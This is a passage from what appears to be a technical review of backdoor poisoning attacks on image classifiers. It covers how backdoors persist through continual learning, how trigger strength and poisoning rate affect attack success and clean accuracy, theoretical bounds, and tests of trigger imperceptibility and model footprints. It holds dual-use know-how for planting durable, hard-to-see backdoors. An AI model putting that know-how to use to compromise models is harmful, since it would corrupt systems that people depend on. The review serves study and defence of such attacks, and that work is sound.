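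When each task was to recognise the ten digits at a different rotation, accuracy on triggered images from the first task was 10% to 14%, compared with 87% to 97% without an attack. Accuracy on the other four tasks hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, where each task was to distinguish two classes, the model gave 99% to 100% of triggered images the attacker's label. The attacker had to put triggered images from the first task into the data for the last task.

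Umer and Polikar describe the effect as forgetting or a "false memory", but they measured it on images that carried the trigger. The results therefore show that the backdoor worked, but not that the model had forgotten the first task. The CIFAR-10 models were also weak, with accuracy as low as 60% on some two-class tasks even without an attack. The poisoned task came last, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive later learning.

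### Backdoors designed to last

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, reversed the order. They planted the backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and followed it through the other four, using ResNet-18 and a continual-learning method that trains the model to reproduce its earlier predictions. Three attacks (the BadNets patch, a trigger that varies between images, and the clean-label attack Narcissus) averaged success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, and their success rates declined as the tasks went on. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model showed a shift from the trigger to the object in the picture.

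Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of the network that training on later tasks would barely change. They picked 200 neurons that mattered most to the first task and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36.

Their "latent task backdoor" uses this difference. The attacker estimates each neuron's importance from how sensitive the loss is to it and selects most of the top 2%. The attacker adds a fixed amount to these neurons' weights, then trains the model on triggered images, with a second loss term to preserve accuracy on clean images. All later tasks use clean data and code the attacker hasn't tampered with. When Guo and colleagues put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it failed from the second task onward.

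The latent backdoor averaged a 90% success rate over the five tasks. A "blind" version, in which the attacker alters the code that computes the loss for every task, averaged 92%. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and learning method, the latent attack's lowest success rate was 82%. It lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-18 by about 4 to 5 percentage points, more than most attacks described so far.

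These attackers control the training of a whole task or the code for all tasks, so they are more like a dishonest model supplier than someone who posts pictures online. The main trigger was a visible black patch of 4×4 pixels, so the experiments do not show that an invisible mask would last as long. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), the attacker also controls training. They first train a backdoored model, then move the weights to a region where further training is less likely to remove the backdoor.

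Persistence also depends on how the victim's model learns. Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in every task, yet against five ordinary continual-learning methods the latent attack succeeded only 9% to 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 68% on Tiny-ImageNet. Their models used a pretrained transformer with fixed weights, so the attack could not store the backdoor in the transformer's own neurons, whereas it had done so in ResNet-18's. The ordinary methods also made only one pass through each task's data, at a low learning rate. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary too much between methods for any one success rate to be typical.

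*Attack On Prompt* (2024) considers models that keep a pretrained network and learn small additions to it for each task. Its attacker has less access, supplying the images for one class and poisoning a few of them. The attacker wants the model to assign any triggered image to that class at any later time. This does not require access to the training code, or false labels, since the poisoned images really belong to the class.

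## How trigger strength and the number of poisoned images trade against success and accuracy

Attackers who poison a dataset, whether before training or during an update, choose the number of poisoned images, the strength of the trigger in those images, and the strength of the trigger in the images they later show the model. Attack success and clean accuracy depend on all three. Most experiments use the same trigger in training and at test time, so raising the "trigger strength" changes both strengths at once. Some results seem to conflict only because one experiment changed both strengths together and another changed just one.

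### The 2018 intensity test

Liao and colleagues varied the strength of the adaptive mask and the static lattice mask in their model-update attack on traffic signs. They assumed that an attacker using the adaptive mask had full knowledge, while one using the lattice knew the data but not the model. They tried maximum intensity changes from 4 to 10, with 4 to 8 poisoned images in each batch of 128, and averaged the success rate over the five pairs of classes. Success rose roughly linearly with the adaptive mask's strength, but it went up and down with the lattice, even when the number of poisoned images stayed the same.

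They argue that a stronger adaptive mask moves an image closer to the boundary of the target class, so training has less to do. A stronger lattice brightens the same pixels further but does not necessarily move the image toward the target class. That could explain why success rose more slowly with the lattice, but not why it sometimes fell, since a brighter lattice should still be easier to detect. Chance is a more likely cause of the drops, because each figure again averages only five pairs of classes.

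Without poisoning, the adaptive mask almost never worked, even at strength 10, so the mask alone does not explain the rise.

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker trigger by poisoning more images. With eight or more poisoned images per batch, strengthening the adaptive mask added little because most attacks already succeeded. The lattice depended more on the number of poisoned images. At strength 10, going from four to eight per batch sharply raised its success rate but doubled its accuracy loss, while the adaptive mask's results hardly changed. Liao and colleagues reported only success rates for the test that varied trigger strength, so that test does not show how strength affected accuracy.

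### More poisoned images

*BackdoorBench* tested 12 attacks at five poisoning rates: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. On CIFAR-10, with no defence in place, attack success rose with the rate in most cases. Measurements during training suggest that this is because higher rates let the poisoned images dominate the weight updates. Poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones, and these gradients were more similar to one another because the images all had the same target class. At 0.1%, there were too few poisoned images to dominate. Different ways of choosing which images to poison gave different success rates at 1%, but mostly similar ones at 10%.

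Once a trigger works almost every time, poisoning more images can barely raise the success rate but can still lower clean accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested a visible white square on older classifiers, such as random forests and linear support vector machines, with 5% to 20% of the images poisoned. The success rate was at least 96.67% in every test. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 points on handwritten digits, but a linear model lost 3.3 points on clothing pictures when 20% of the images were poisoned. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, also found that success generally rises with the poisoning rate while clean accuracy falls.

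A low poisoning rate does not guarantee a small accuracy loss, though. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) optimises a separate trigger for each image. Its attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on four datasets at every poisoning rate tested. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 90.58%. Across the tests, clean accuracy was within one to two percentage points of unpoisoned models' accuracy, a larger gap than the adaptive mask caused in most of the 2018 tests.

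Clean-label attacks need to poison a large share of the target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested two such attacks with 10% of that class poisoned. The soft stripes of Barni and colleagues succeeded 48.18% of the time, and the label-consistent attack only 1.78%. The paper's main experiments therefore poisoned half of the class.

Poisoning more images can also make a backdoor easier to remove. *BackdoorBench* tested several defences that fine-tune the model, meaning they continue training it on a small set of clean images. As the poisoning rate increased, attack success against these defences first rose and then fell sharply. With the label-consistent attack, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning had more errors to correct at the 10% rate, so it changed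 the weights more and disrupted the backdoor.

The 7-point drop in accuracy probably occurs because the network never sees a clean image of the target class in training, an explanation missing from the benchmark. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training data, so a clean-label attack with a 10% poisoning rate has to put the trigger on every image of the target class. If the network then fails to recognise most clean images from that one class in ten, its accuracy falls by several points. Barni and colleagues had warned of this effect.

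Another defence looks for poisoned images among those with the lowest loss early in training. Against the same attack, at a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images it picked out were poisoned, but at 10% all 500 were.

### How much of a class an attacker can poison

Yu and colleagues studied how clean accuracy depends on the share of the target class that an attacker poisons, in both theory and experiment. Let $\beta$ be that share and $N$ the number of training images. For a network of fixed size, they proved that with high probability

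$$\text{clean test error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2\beta}{1-\beta}\times \text{training error} \;+\; \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{N}}.$$

The proof treats the images the attacker did not poison as an ordinary clean sample and applies standard results to them. As the attacker poisons more of the class, the remaining images represent the class less well and the guarantee weakens. The bound multiplies the training error by 4 with no poisoning, by 6 when half the class is poisoned, and by 12 at 80%. This factor grows without limit as the poisoned fraction $\beta$ approaches 1. Even without poisoning, the bound is too loose to predict actual accuracy.

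They poisoned 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and left the labels correct. They tested three kinds of trigger at three strengths each: random noise, a faint blend with a picture from another class, and their own design, which covers most of the picture with adversarial noise and fills the top left corner with a pattern that a small network can easily learn. The table gives clean accuracy for five of these nine triggers, with accuracy on clean airplanes in brackets. Strength is the maximum change in intensity.

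| Trigger | 1,000 poisoned (20% of class) | 2,000 (40%) | 3,000 (60%) | 4,000 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strength 8 | 92% (91%) | 92% (91%) | 91% (90%) | 90% (88%) |
| Random noise, strength 32 | 91% (92%) | 90% (89%) | 89% (89%) | 89% (87%) |
| Blend with 25% of another picture | 92% (90%) | 91% (90%) | 89% (89%) | 88% (87%) |
| Their own trigger, strength 16 | 92% (92%) | 90% (91%) | 90% (89%) | 89% (88%) |
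| Their own trigger, strength 32 | 90% (90%) | 91% (90%) | 90% (89%) | 90% (88%) |

Averaged over all nine triggers, raising the number of poisoned images from 1,000 to 4,000 lowered accuracy by 2 points overall and by 3.3 points on airplanes. The network evidently learned to recognise clean airplanes quite well from the remaining 1,000 clean pictures. Airplanes are a tenth of the test images, so they account for about a third of a point of the overall loss. The rest must have come from the other nine classes, although the attacker altered none of their images. Yu and colleagues do not explain this.

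### Strength matters more than numbers

Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of their own trigger and the number of poisoned images together. The table shows attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same strength limit in training and testing.

| Maximum intensity change | 300 poisoned images (6% of class) | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 33% | 47% |
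| 16 | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| 24 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 32 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The test included images of airplanes, the target class, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. At strength 8, more than tripling the number of poisoned images raised success from 14% to 47%. Doubling the strength instead, with only 300 poisoned images, raised it to 86%. Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 93% and showed no consistent trend with trigger strength or the number of poisoned images. Results were similar for a second network, VGG-16, and for three other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, with 0.8% of the images poisoned, success was 9% at strength 8, 82% at 16 and 99% at 32.

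Attack success can rise even more steeply with trigger strength when the trigger is a simple fixed pattern. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a random noise pattern that raised or lowered every pixel value by 16 succeeded 12% of the time, while one that changed every value by 32 succeeded 99% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also tested the backdoored networks on the trigger alone, without a picture underneath, which helps explain why faint triggers fail. At strength 8, ResNet-18 assigned 80%, 92% and 98% of these inputs to the target class for the three numbers of poisoned images, although the attack on real pictures succeeded only 14%, 33% and 47% of the time. Placing the trigger on a plain grey background gave similar results. The network had apparently learned the trigger, but in a real picture the ordinary features of a cat or a ship outweighed it. The test did not include an unpoisoned network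 for comparison, which might also classify some nearly blank images as airplanes. If this explanation is right, an attacker whose faint trigger fails may not need more poisoned images and could instead use a stronger trigger at test time.

### Different strengths in training and at test time

*BackdoorBench* varied the trigger's strength in training and at test time separately for two attacks on CIFAR-10. The blended pattern of Chen and colleagues had blending ratios from 0.01 to 0.4, and the soft stripes had strengths from 5 to 40. Once the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn, stronger test triggers generally activated the backdoor more often. For the blended pattern at a 5% poisoning rate, learning required a training ratio of about 0.05. A higher poisoning rate made the backdoor respond to a wider range of test triggers.

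The benchmark also counted the active neurons in each layer. In a network trained on a strongly blended pattern, weakly blended test images activated far fewer neurons than strongly blended ones, and the activity they caused faded quickly from layer to layer. A backdoor learned from a strong trigger may therefore not be activated by a weak one.

Trigger strength means different things for different attacks. In the benchmark, grid size mattered most for the WaNet warp, and changing the other setting had an effect only once the grid was fine enough.

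### Bounds on both kinds of error

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues derived limits on how well any attack with a fixed added trigger can work. They assumed two classes and an attacker who adds one fixed trigger $\eta$ to a random share $\rho$ of the training images, relabels those images as the target class, and uses the same trigger at test time.

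They measured error as the gap between the probability a model predicts and the correct one. Leaving out constants, and using the simplest of the loss functions they allow, their upper bounds are

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{E+T}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{error on triggered images} \le \frac{E+T}{\rho}.$$

$E$ is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned images it was trained to classify. This error usually shrinks as the dataset grows. $T$ measures how much clean and triggered images overlap. It is the probability that a clean image differs from its class average, along the trigger's direction, by at least a quarter of the trigger's length.

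At a poisoning rate of $\rho = 0.05$, the bound for clean images is 1.05 times $E+T$, while the bound for triggered images is 20 times $E+T$. Poisoning more images tightens the bound for triggered images and loosens the one for clean images.

The trigger's length and direction affect clean accuracy and attack success through $T$. Suppose clean images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction. A trigger of length 8 gives $T \approx 4.6\%$, because a quarter of its length is two standard deviations. At length 12, $T$ is about 0.3%, but it rises to 13% if the standard deviation doubles. A longer trigger therefore improves both clean accuracy and attack success, and a trigger of given length works best in the direction in which clean images vary least. The bounds require the trigger to be long compared with its component pointing from one class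 toward the other.

Wang, Xian and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that overlap between triggered and clean images causes errors. If some triggered images look just like clean ones, the model has to treat both the same way and will get one group or the other wrong.

The theory counts an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors, on both clean and triggered images, shrink as fast with more data as a clean model's. For an attack on normally distributed images to succeed, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Going from a thousand images to a million doubles the logarithm, so the required length increases by a factor of only 1.4.

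If clean images do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works in that direction. For example, if a pixel is black in every clean image, a sufficiently flexible model can detect the trigger from the slightest brightening of that pixel. Wang, Xian and colleagues attribute the success of invisible triggers to this lack of variation, since photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Their explanation also fits the 2018 result on handwritten digits, where a change of 1 was enough.

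Their experiments suggest that real networks need a clearer signal than the theorem requires. They put a square patch in the lower right corner of handwritten digits, where the background is normally black. With a pixel value of 3, the attack succeeded 91% of the time and clean accuracy was 89%. With a value of 30, both were 99%. On CIFAR-10, raising the patch's value from 15 to 30 increased success from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. In these tests, a stronger trigger improved both success and clean accuracy, as the bounds suggest.

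A simulation confirmed that a trigger's direction affects its success. It used two side-by-side clusters of points that varied less vertically than horizontally. Of the five trigger directions tested, the vertical one gave the lowest error on triggered points.

### When a stronger training trigger backfires

Flynn and colleagues distinguished the trigger's strength in the training images from its strength at test time. They argue that an attacker can often choose any training strength, but that constraints such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign limit the test strength. They therefore fixed the test strength and studied how the training strength affects the attack.

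The model is a linear classifier with two classes. It gives each image a score, the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of its pixel values, and chooses the target class if the score is positive. The images of each class follow a normal distribution around that class's average, $\mu$ for the target class and $-\mu$ for the other. The attacker takes a fraction $\phi$ of the training set, all from the other class, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each image and changes the labels to the target class. The trigger's direction $v$ is a unit vector, and $\alpha$ is the training strength, although earlier formulas used $\alpha$ for the poisoning rate.

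What matters for the attack is $h = v^\top\theta$, the amount that one unit of trigger adds to an image's score. For a squared loss, which penalises scores that differ from +1 for the target class or −1 for the other, and for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, Flynn and colleagues proved that in large datasets

$$h(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

with

$$A = \tau\phi\, g_v\,(1 + 2\tau(1-\phi)g_\mu), \quad B = 1 + \tau g_\mu, \quad C = \tau\phi\, g_v\,(1 + \tau(1-\phi)g_\mu).$$

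The constant $g_v$ is larger when clean images vary less in the trigger's direction, and $g_\mu$ is larger when the classes are easier to separate. The value of $\tau$ depends on the data and training set-up but not on the trigger's strength.

With a poisoning fraction of 0.05 and the other constants set to 1, $A = 0.05 \times 2.9 = 0.145$, $B = 2$ and $C = 0.05 \times 1.95 = 0.0975$. At a training strength of $\alpha = 1$, $h = 0.145/2.0975 \approx 0.069$. It peaks at 0.164 when $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C} \approx 4.5$, then falls to 0.071 by $\alpha = 20$.

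A weak trigger hardly changes an image's score, so giving it weight during training lowers the loss only slightly. When the trigger is strong, a small weight is enough. At $\alpha = 20$, a weight of 0.071 adds $20 \times 0.071 \approx 1.4$ to each poisoned image's score, which brings the average close to the target of +1, and a larger weight would overshoot. Because the learned weight is so small, a weaker trigger at test time adds too little to change the label.

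The other quantity is $h_\mu = \mu^\top\theta$, the average score of clean images from the target class. With the same constants, it is

$$h_\mu(\alpha) \approx \frac{0.9 + 0.0475\alpha^2}{2 + 0.0975\alpha^2}.$$

Clean images from the other class have an average score of $-h_\mu$, and a trigger of strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ moves that average to $\alpha_{\text{test}}h - h_\mu$. If the new average is positive, more than half of the triggered images get the target label. The last two columns below are calculated from these formulas and compare a fixed test strength of 4 with a test strength that always equals the training strength.

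| Training strength | $h$ | $h_\mu$ | Average triggered score, test strength 4 | Average triggered score, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.468 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | −0.20 | +0.93 |

When the test trigger's strength is fixed, the attack works on most images only if the training strength is near the value where success peaks. When the training and test strengths are equal, a stronger trigger always increases success. An attacker who trained the model at strength 1 could still succeed on most images with a test strength above 6.5, while training at 4.5 lowers that threshold to 2.9.

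In the formulas, a larger poisoning fraction $\phi$ raises $h$ far more for a weak trigger than for a strong one, and it lowers $h_\mu$ at any training strength. At a training strength of 1, raising $\phi$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increases $h$ from 0.069 to 0.220 and lowers $h_\mu$ from 0.452 to 0.322. At a strength of 20, the same change leaves $h$ at 0.071 and lowers $h_\mu$ from 0.485 to 0.442.

### Why clean accuracy rises with strength

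Without a trigger, the poisoned images would be images with wrong labels, and the model would have to distort how it classifies clean images to fit them. A strong trigger distinguishes the poisoned images, so the model can fit them with a small weight on the trigger and use the rest of its weights for the clean classes. This is why $h_\mu$ rises in the table.

That alone would not guarantee better accuracy, because doubling all the weights doubles $h_\mu$ without changing any labels. Accuracy improves because limited training data leaves random errors in the learned weights, and as $h_\mu$ grows, the difference between the classes becomes larger relative to this noise. When Flynn and colleagues applied their theory to about 9,600 CIFAR-10 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, the noise made up about 20% of the variance in the scores. With unlimited data there would be no such noise,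 and clean accuracy would not depend on $h_\mu$.

They also proved that, for a given strength, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which clean images vary least. The 2026 checkerboard uses this principle. If the variance in the trigger's direction is 0.25 and the other constants remain 1, then $g_v = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and a training strength of 1 gives $h = 0.056$. Raising the variance to 4 lowers $g_v$ to 0.2 and $h$ to 0.014. Higher variance also moves the peak to a greater training strength.

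The formulas above hold for the squared loss. For other common losses, including the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues proved that the weight on the trigger still peaks at a finite strength and then fades toward zero. Their result on clean images is weaker for these losses. The model approaches one trained without the poisoned images as the strength grows without limit, but they did not prove that accuracy on those clean images improves with every increase in strength.

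### The test on a deep network

Flynn and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the data by adding a two-by-two patch to the top left corner of airplane pictures and labelling them as automobiles. They varied the patch's strength in training from 0 to 1.5 in 20 steps, kept it at 0.5 in testing, and averaged each result over 25 runs. A strength of 0.5 raises each pixel value in the patch by about 37 on the 0 to 255 scale, and 1.5 raises it by about 110.

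All three predictions held. As the trigger strength used in training increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate test of 20 trigger directions, the attack worked best in the directions where the images varied least. The decline in attack success matches what *BackdoorBench* found for blended patterns, where networks that had learned a strong trigger responded poorly to a weak one.

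This does not contradict the 2018 intensity test. Liao and colleagues used the same mask in training and at test time, so both strengths rose together from 4 to 10, as in the last column of the table above. With the example's constants, the average triggered score in that case is

$$\frac{0.0975\alpha^2 - 0.9}{2 + 0.0975\alpha^2},$$

which increases at every strength. The experiments by Wang, Xian and colleagues and the table of strengths from Yu and colleagues also tied the two strengths together, and success rose there too. None of these tests shows whether the improvement came from the stronger training images or the stronger test images. Flynn and colleagues also repeated their experiment at other test strengths and marked the points where the two strengths were equal. A line through those points, rather than a curve for one test strength, is the proper comparison with the 2018 result.

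The comparison shows only that the results are compatible, because the linear formulas assume a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and the adaptive mask pushes images toward the target class. The lattice fits that assumption better, but the theory predicts a smooth curve for any fixed pattern, while the observed results rise and fall.

### What linear theory leaves out

A linear model responds to a trigger in proportion to its strength, whatever the picture underneath. A deep network can show no response below some threshold and a full response just above it, or it can respond only in certain pictures. The jump from 12% to 99% success when random noise doubled in strength may reflect such a threshold, although a linear classifier's success rate can also rise steeply when most images have similar scores. The formulas also do not cover triggers that change from picture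 to picture, such as WaNet's warp or ISSBA's hidden messages, because these have no single direction $v$.

The theory also cannot describe the course of training. The linear model's loss has a single lowest point, so its final weights do not depend on the order of the images or on when training stops. In a deep network, accuracy and the backdoor's success rate can both rise and fall during training, as they did in the 2018 test on CIFAR-10.

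The lowest-variance rule is also less reliable for a network that processes images through small filters. In the checkerboard study, a pattern optimised for low variance across colours succeeded only 10% of the time. The ResNet-18 test supports the rule for one pair of classes and agrees with the predicted trends, but those trends may have different causes in a deep network. For instance, the noise that explains the rise in clean accuracy in the linear model might not explain it in ResNet-18.

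Both theories also hold the poisoning rate fixed as the dataset grows. Wang, Xian and colleagues do not settle when an attack can succeed if the poisoned share shrinks toward zero, but they expect the answer to depend on the data and the learning method. This case is closest to the attacks that poison the fewest images, such as one that poisons 20 of 50,000.

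## Whether an invisible trigger leaves other traces

Limiting the maximum intensity change does not guarantee that people will miss the trigger, or that the backdoor will leave no other evidence in the images or inside the model. Researchers usually support the claim that a trigger is imperceptible with example pictures and a few image-quality scores, and sometimes with a test on people.

### Four ways to score a change

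Suppose a patch of plain grey has a value of 100 at every pixel. One trigger brightens every pixel by 5. Another is the 2018 lattice at strength 10, which brightens one pixel in four by 10. The mean squared change is 25 in both cases, so both have the same PSNR:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 34.2 \text{ decibels}.$$

Yet the first trigger only makes the patch slightly lighter, while the second puts a grid of dots on it.

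SSIM, the structural similarity index, can tell them apart. For a patch $x$ and its altered version $y$, it is

$$\left(1-\frac{(m_x-m_y)^2}{m_x^2+m_y^2+a}\right)\left(1-\frac{d}{s_x+s_y+b}\right),$$

where $m$ is a patch's average, $s$ its variance and $d$ the variance of the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two patches. The constants $a$ and $b$ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. The even brightening scores 0.999 and the lattice 0.76. If the same lattice lies on a textured patch with a standard deviation of 30, it scores 0.99, because the texture swamps the dots. Programs compute SSIM in many small windows and average the results, so a few plain areas where the trigger shows have little effect on the final score.

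LPIPS weights the differences between two pictures' internal features to match people's judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0.

A perceptual hash, or pHash, reduces a picture to a fingerprint of 64 bits that describes its broad structure. The similarity of two pictures is the share of bits that agree:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{number of differing bits}}{64}\right)\times 100\%.$$

Two 64-bit perceptual hashes that differ in one bit are 98.4% similar. Websites use these hashes to find resized or compressed copies of a picture, so the hashes are designed to ignore fine detail.

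### What the 2018 checks could detect

Liao and colleagues used the perceptual hash to compare their lattice mask at strength 10 with their adaptive mask at strength 6, since these had worked about equally well. They added each mask to 100 test images for each of the five pairs of traffic signs. The average similarity to the original was 99.5% for the lattice and 99.1% for the adaptive mask, which means that fewer than one of the hash's 64 bits changed on average.

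That is weak evidence for the lattice. The lattice brightens the whole image slightly, but otherwise it is a pattern that repeats every two pixels, and a fingerprint that captures broad structure discards such fine detail.

In the second check, Liao and colleagues measured fine detail directly. They split each image into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, dropped the low ones and averaged the strength of the rest. The average was 22.4 million for the original images, 22.5 million with the lattice and 22.3 million with the adaptive mask. But the masks alone averaged only about 26,000, roughly a thousandth of the images' average, so they could hardly have changed it, whatever their shape.

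The spread of the values is more informative. Across the high frequencies, the lattice had a standard deviation of 410,000, more than eight times the adaptive mask's 49,000, because the lattice is so regular. On a 32-by-32 image, its even brightening, two sets of stripes and checkerboard occupy only four of the 1,024 frequencies. The stripes and checkerboard are three sharp spikes at the highest frequencies, where photographs usually contain little. Liao and colleagues called the lattice less ideal because of its larger spread. Anyone who examined those three frequencies, instead of an average over all of them, would be much more likely to find the lattice.

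### Asking people

The 2018 study did not test its masks on viewers. Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet, the attack that bends the picture slightly, on 40 people. They mixed 25 traffic-sign images with warped versions of them, explained the attack to the participants and asked whether each picture was genuine. They ran the same test with four older triggers.

| Trigger | Wrong answers on triggered images | Wrong answers on clean images | Wrong answers overall |
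|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Soft stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp is clearly harder to spot than the other triggers, but "imperceptible" overstates the result, because participants still answered correctly 72% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Some noticed that a round sign was not quite round or that a straight edge curved. In the later LIRA test, which used the same number of people and pictures, participants did no better than guessing.

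Neither test resembles ordinary work with a dataset. Participants knew that someone had altered some of the pictures, and half of the pictures carried a trigger. A reviewer who doesn't expect tampering and sees one poisoned image in a hundred would probably miss a larger share of the triggers.

Xiang and colleagues tested InvLBA, their 2026 attack on image generators, differently. They showed 20 people groups of five pictures, one poisoned and four clean, and asked them to find the poisoned one. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets, and the participants had heard beforehand what triggers typically look like. On average, they chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing. The figure ranged from 79.45% to 80.78% across the datasets.

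This is good evidence that people could not pick out InvLBA's poisoned images, but it may not apply to masks added to photographs, which lack the usual flaws of generated pictures.

### Ten attacks measured in three places

A trigger that people cannot see may still leave traces inside the model. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured such traces for ten attacks. They searched the images, the model's internal features and its weights for footprints, meaning measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour.

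Five of the attacks are familiar from earlier sections: BadNets, the blended pattern of Chen and colleagues (called Blend here), WaNet, BppAttack and Narcissus. The other five are new:

- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between trigger and target class, so that the features of triggered images mix with those of clean ones.
- DFST changes the style of the whole picture, and its attacker controls training.
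- Grond is a clean-label attack whose attacker also controls training and tones down any part of the network that responds too strongly.
- DFBA writes a backdoor directly into the weights of a finished model.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The main experiments used ResNet-18. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

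| Attack and poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – (94.7) | – (73.3) | – (59.2) | – (87.7) |
| BadNets, 5% | 100 (94.5) | 100 (72.9) | 100 (58.4) | 100 (88.3) |
| BadNets, 0.3% | 100 (94.7) | 99.8 (73.5) | 94.0 (59.1) | 86.7 (88.1) |
| Blend, 5% | 99.8 (94.3) | 99.7 (72.4) | 99.4 (58.2) | 98.9 (88.6) |
| Blend, 0.3% | 94.8 (94.8) | 88.6 (73.6) | 84.2 (58.7) | 73.5 (88.6) |
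| WaNet, 5% | 98.5 (93.4) | 99.8 (66.8) | 99.9 (57.9) | 97.2 (86.6) |
| WaNet, 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 95.3 (93.5) | 91.7 (66.6) | 87.9 (58.6) | 61.0 (79.1) |
| BppAttack, 5% | 99.8 (94.4) | 99.9 (73.0) | 98.4 (59.4) | 73.6 (88.9) |
| BppAttack, 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 69.5 (94.6) | 88.0 (73.0) | 4.7 (58.6) | 1.0 (88.3) |
| Adap-Patch, 5% | 30.1 (93.9) | 66.7 (70.9) | 41.6 (57.0) | 20.2 (87.6) |
| Adap-Patch, 0.3% | 92.2 (94.5) | 3.0 (72.7) | 0.3 (58.4) | 0.6 (88.1) |
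| Adap-Blend, 5% | 53.9 (94.0) | 90.6 (71.8) | 96.4 (57.6) | 94.9 (87.6) |
| Adap-Blend, 0.3% | 87.9 (94.6) | 82.0 (72.6) | 81.6 (58.9) | 54.4 (88.5) |
| DFST, 5% | 100 (95.0) | 100 (73.6) | 100 (59.2) | 99.5 (88.7) |
| DFST, 0.3% | 100 (94.8) | 99.9 (73.6) | 99.8 (58.8) | 99.7 (88.4) |
| Narcissus, 5% (CIFAR-100: 0.7%, Tiny-ImageNet: 0.4%) | 100 (94.4) | 70.9 (73.0) | 98.8 (59.0) | 86.1 (87.8) |
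| Narcissus, 0.3% | 98.9 (94.7) | 33.1 (72.8) | 99.0 (59.0) | 13.6 (88.7) |
| Grond, 5% (CIFAR-100: 0.7%, Tiny-ImageNet: 0.4%) | 92.9 (94.7) | 58.7 (74.7) | 76.3 (59.0) | 60.2 (87.0) |
| Grond, 0.3% | 76.6 (94.5) | 43.5 (74.7) | 74.3 (58.7) | 1.8 (87.4) |
| DFBA, no poisoning | 100 (94.3) | 100 (72.0) | 100 (56.0) | 100 (87.6) |

BppAttack needs many poisoned images. When the poisoning rate was reduced from 5% to 2% on CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 99.8% to 69.5%. When the poisoning rate was reduced from 5% to 0.3% on Imagenette, its success rate fell from 73.6% to 1%. WaNet worked better at low poisoning rates but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than six percentage points, which an owner with a comparable clean model would notice.

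Attack success also depended on the network. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 59.5% of the time on the convolutional network VGG-16 and 3.5% of the time on a small vision transformer. WaNet succeeded 99% of the time on VGG-16 and 22% of the time on the transformer.

### Footprints inside the model

To look for traces in the features, Tajalli and colleagues recorded the network's activity just before its last layer. The silhouette score measures whether poisoned and clean images form separate groups there. For each image it is

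$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to images in the same group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. Distances of 2 and 8 give 0.75, a clear separation, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. A second measure, DSWD, compares the distributions of triggered and clean images along the directions that best distinguish classes.

For the weights, they examined the network's channels, each of which is the output of one filter. UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and it can be computed without images. TAC is the average change in a channel's activity when the trigger is added. A channel can score high on either measure for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, so the researchers introduced a combined measure, TUP, which multiplies a channel's UCLC by the ratio of its TAC in the backdoored model to its TAC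 in a clean model.

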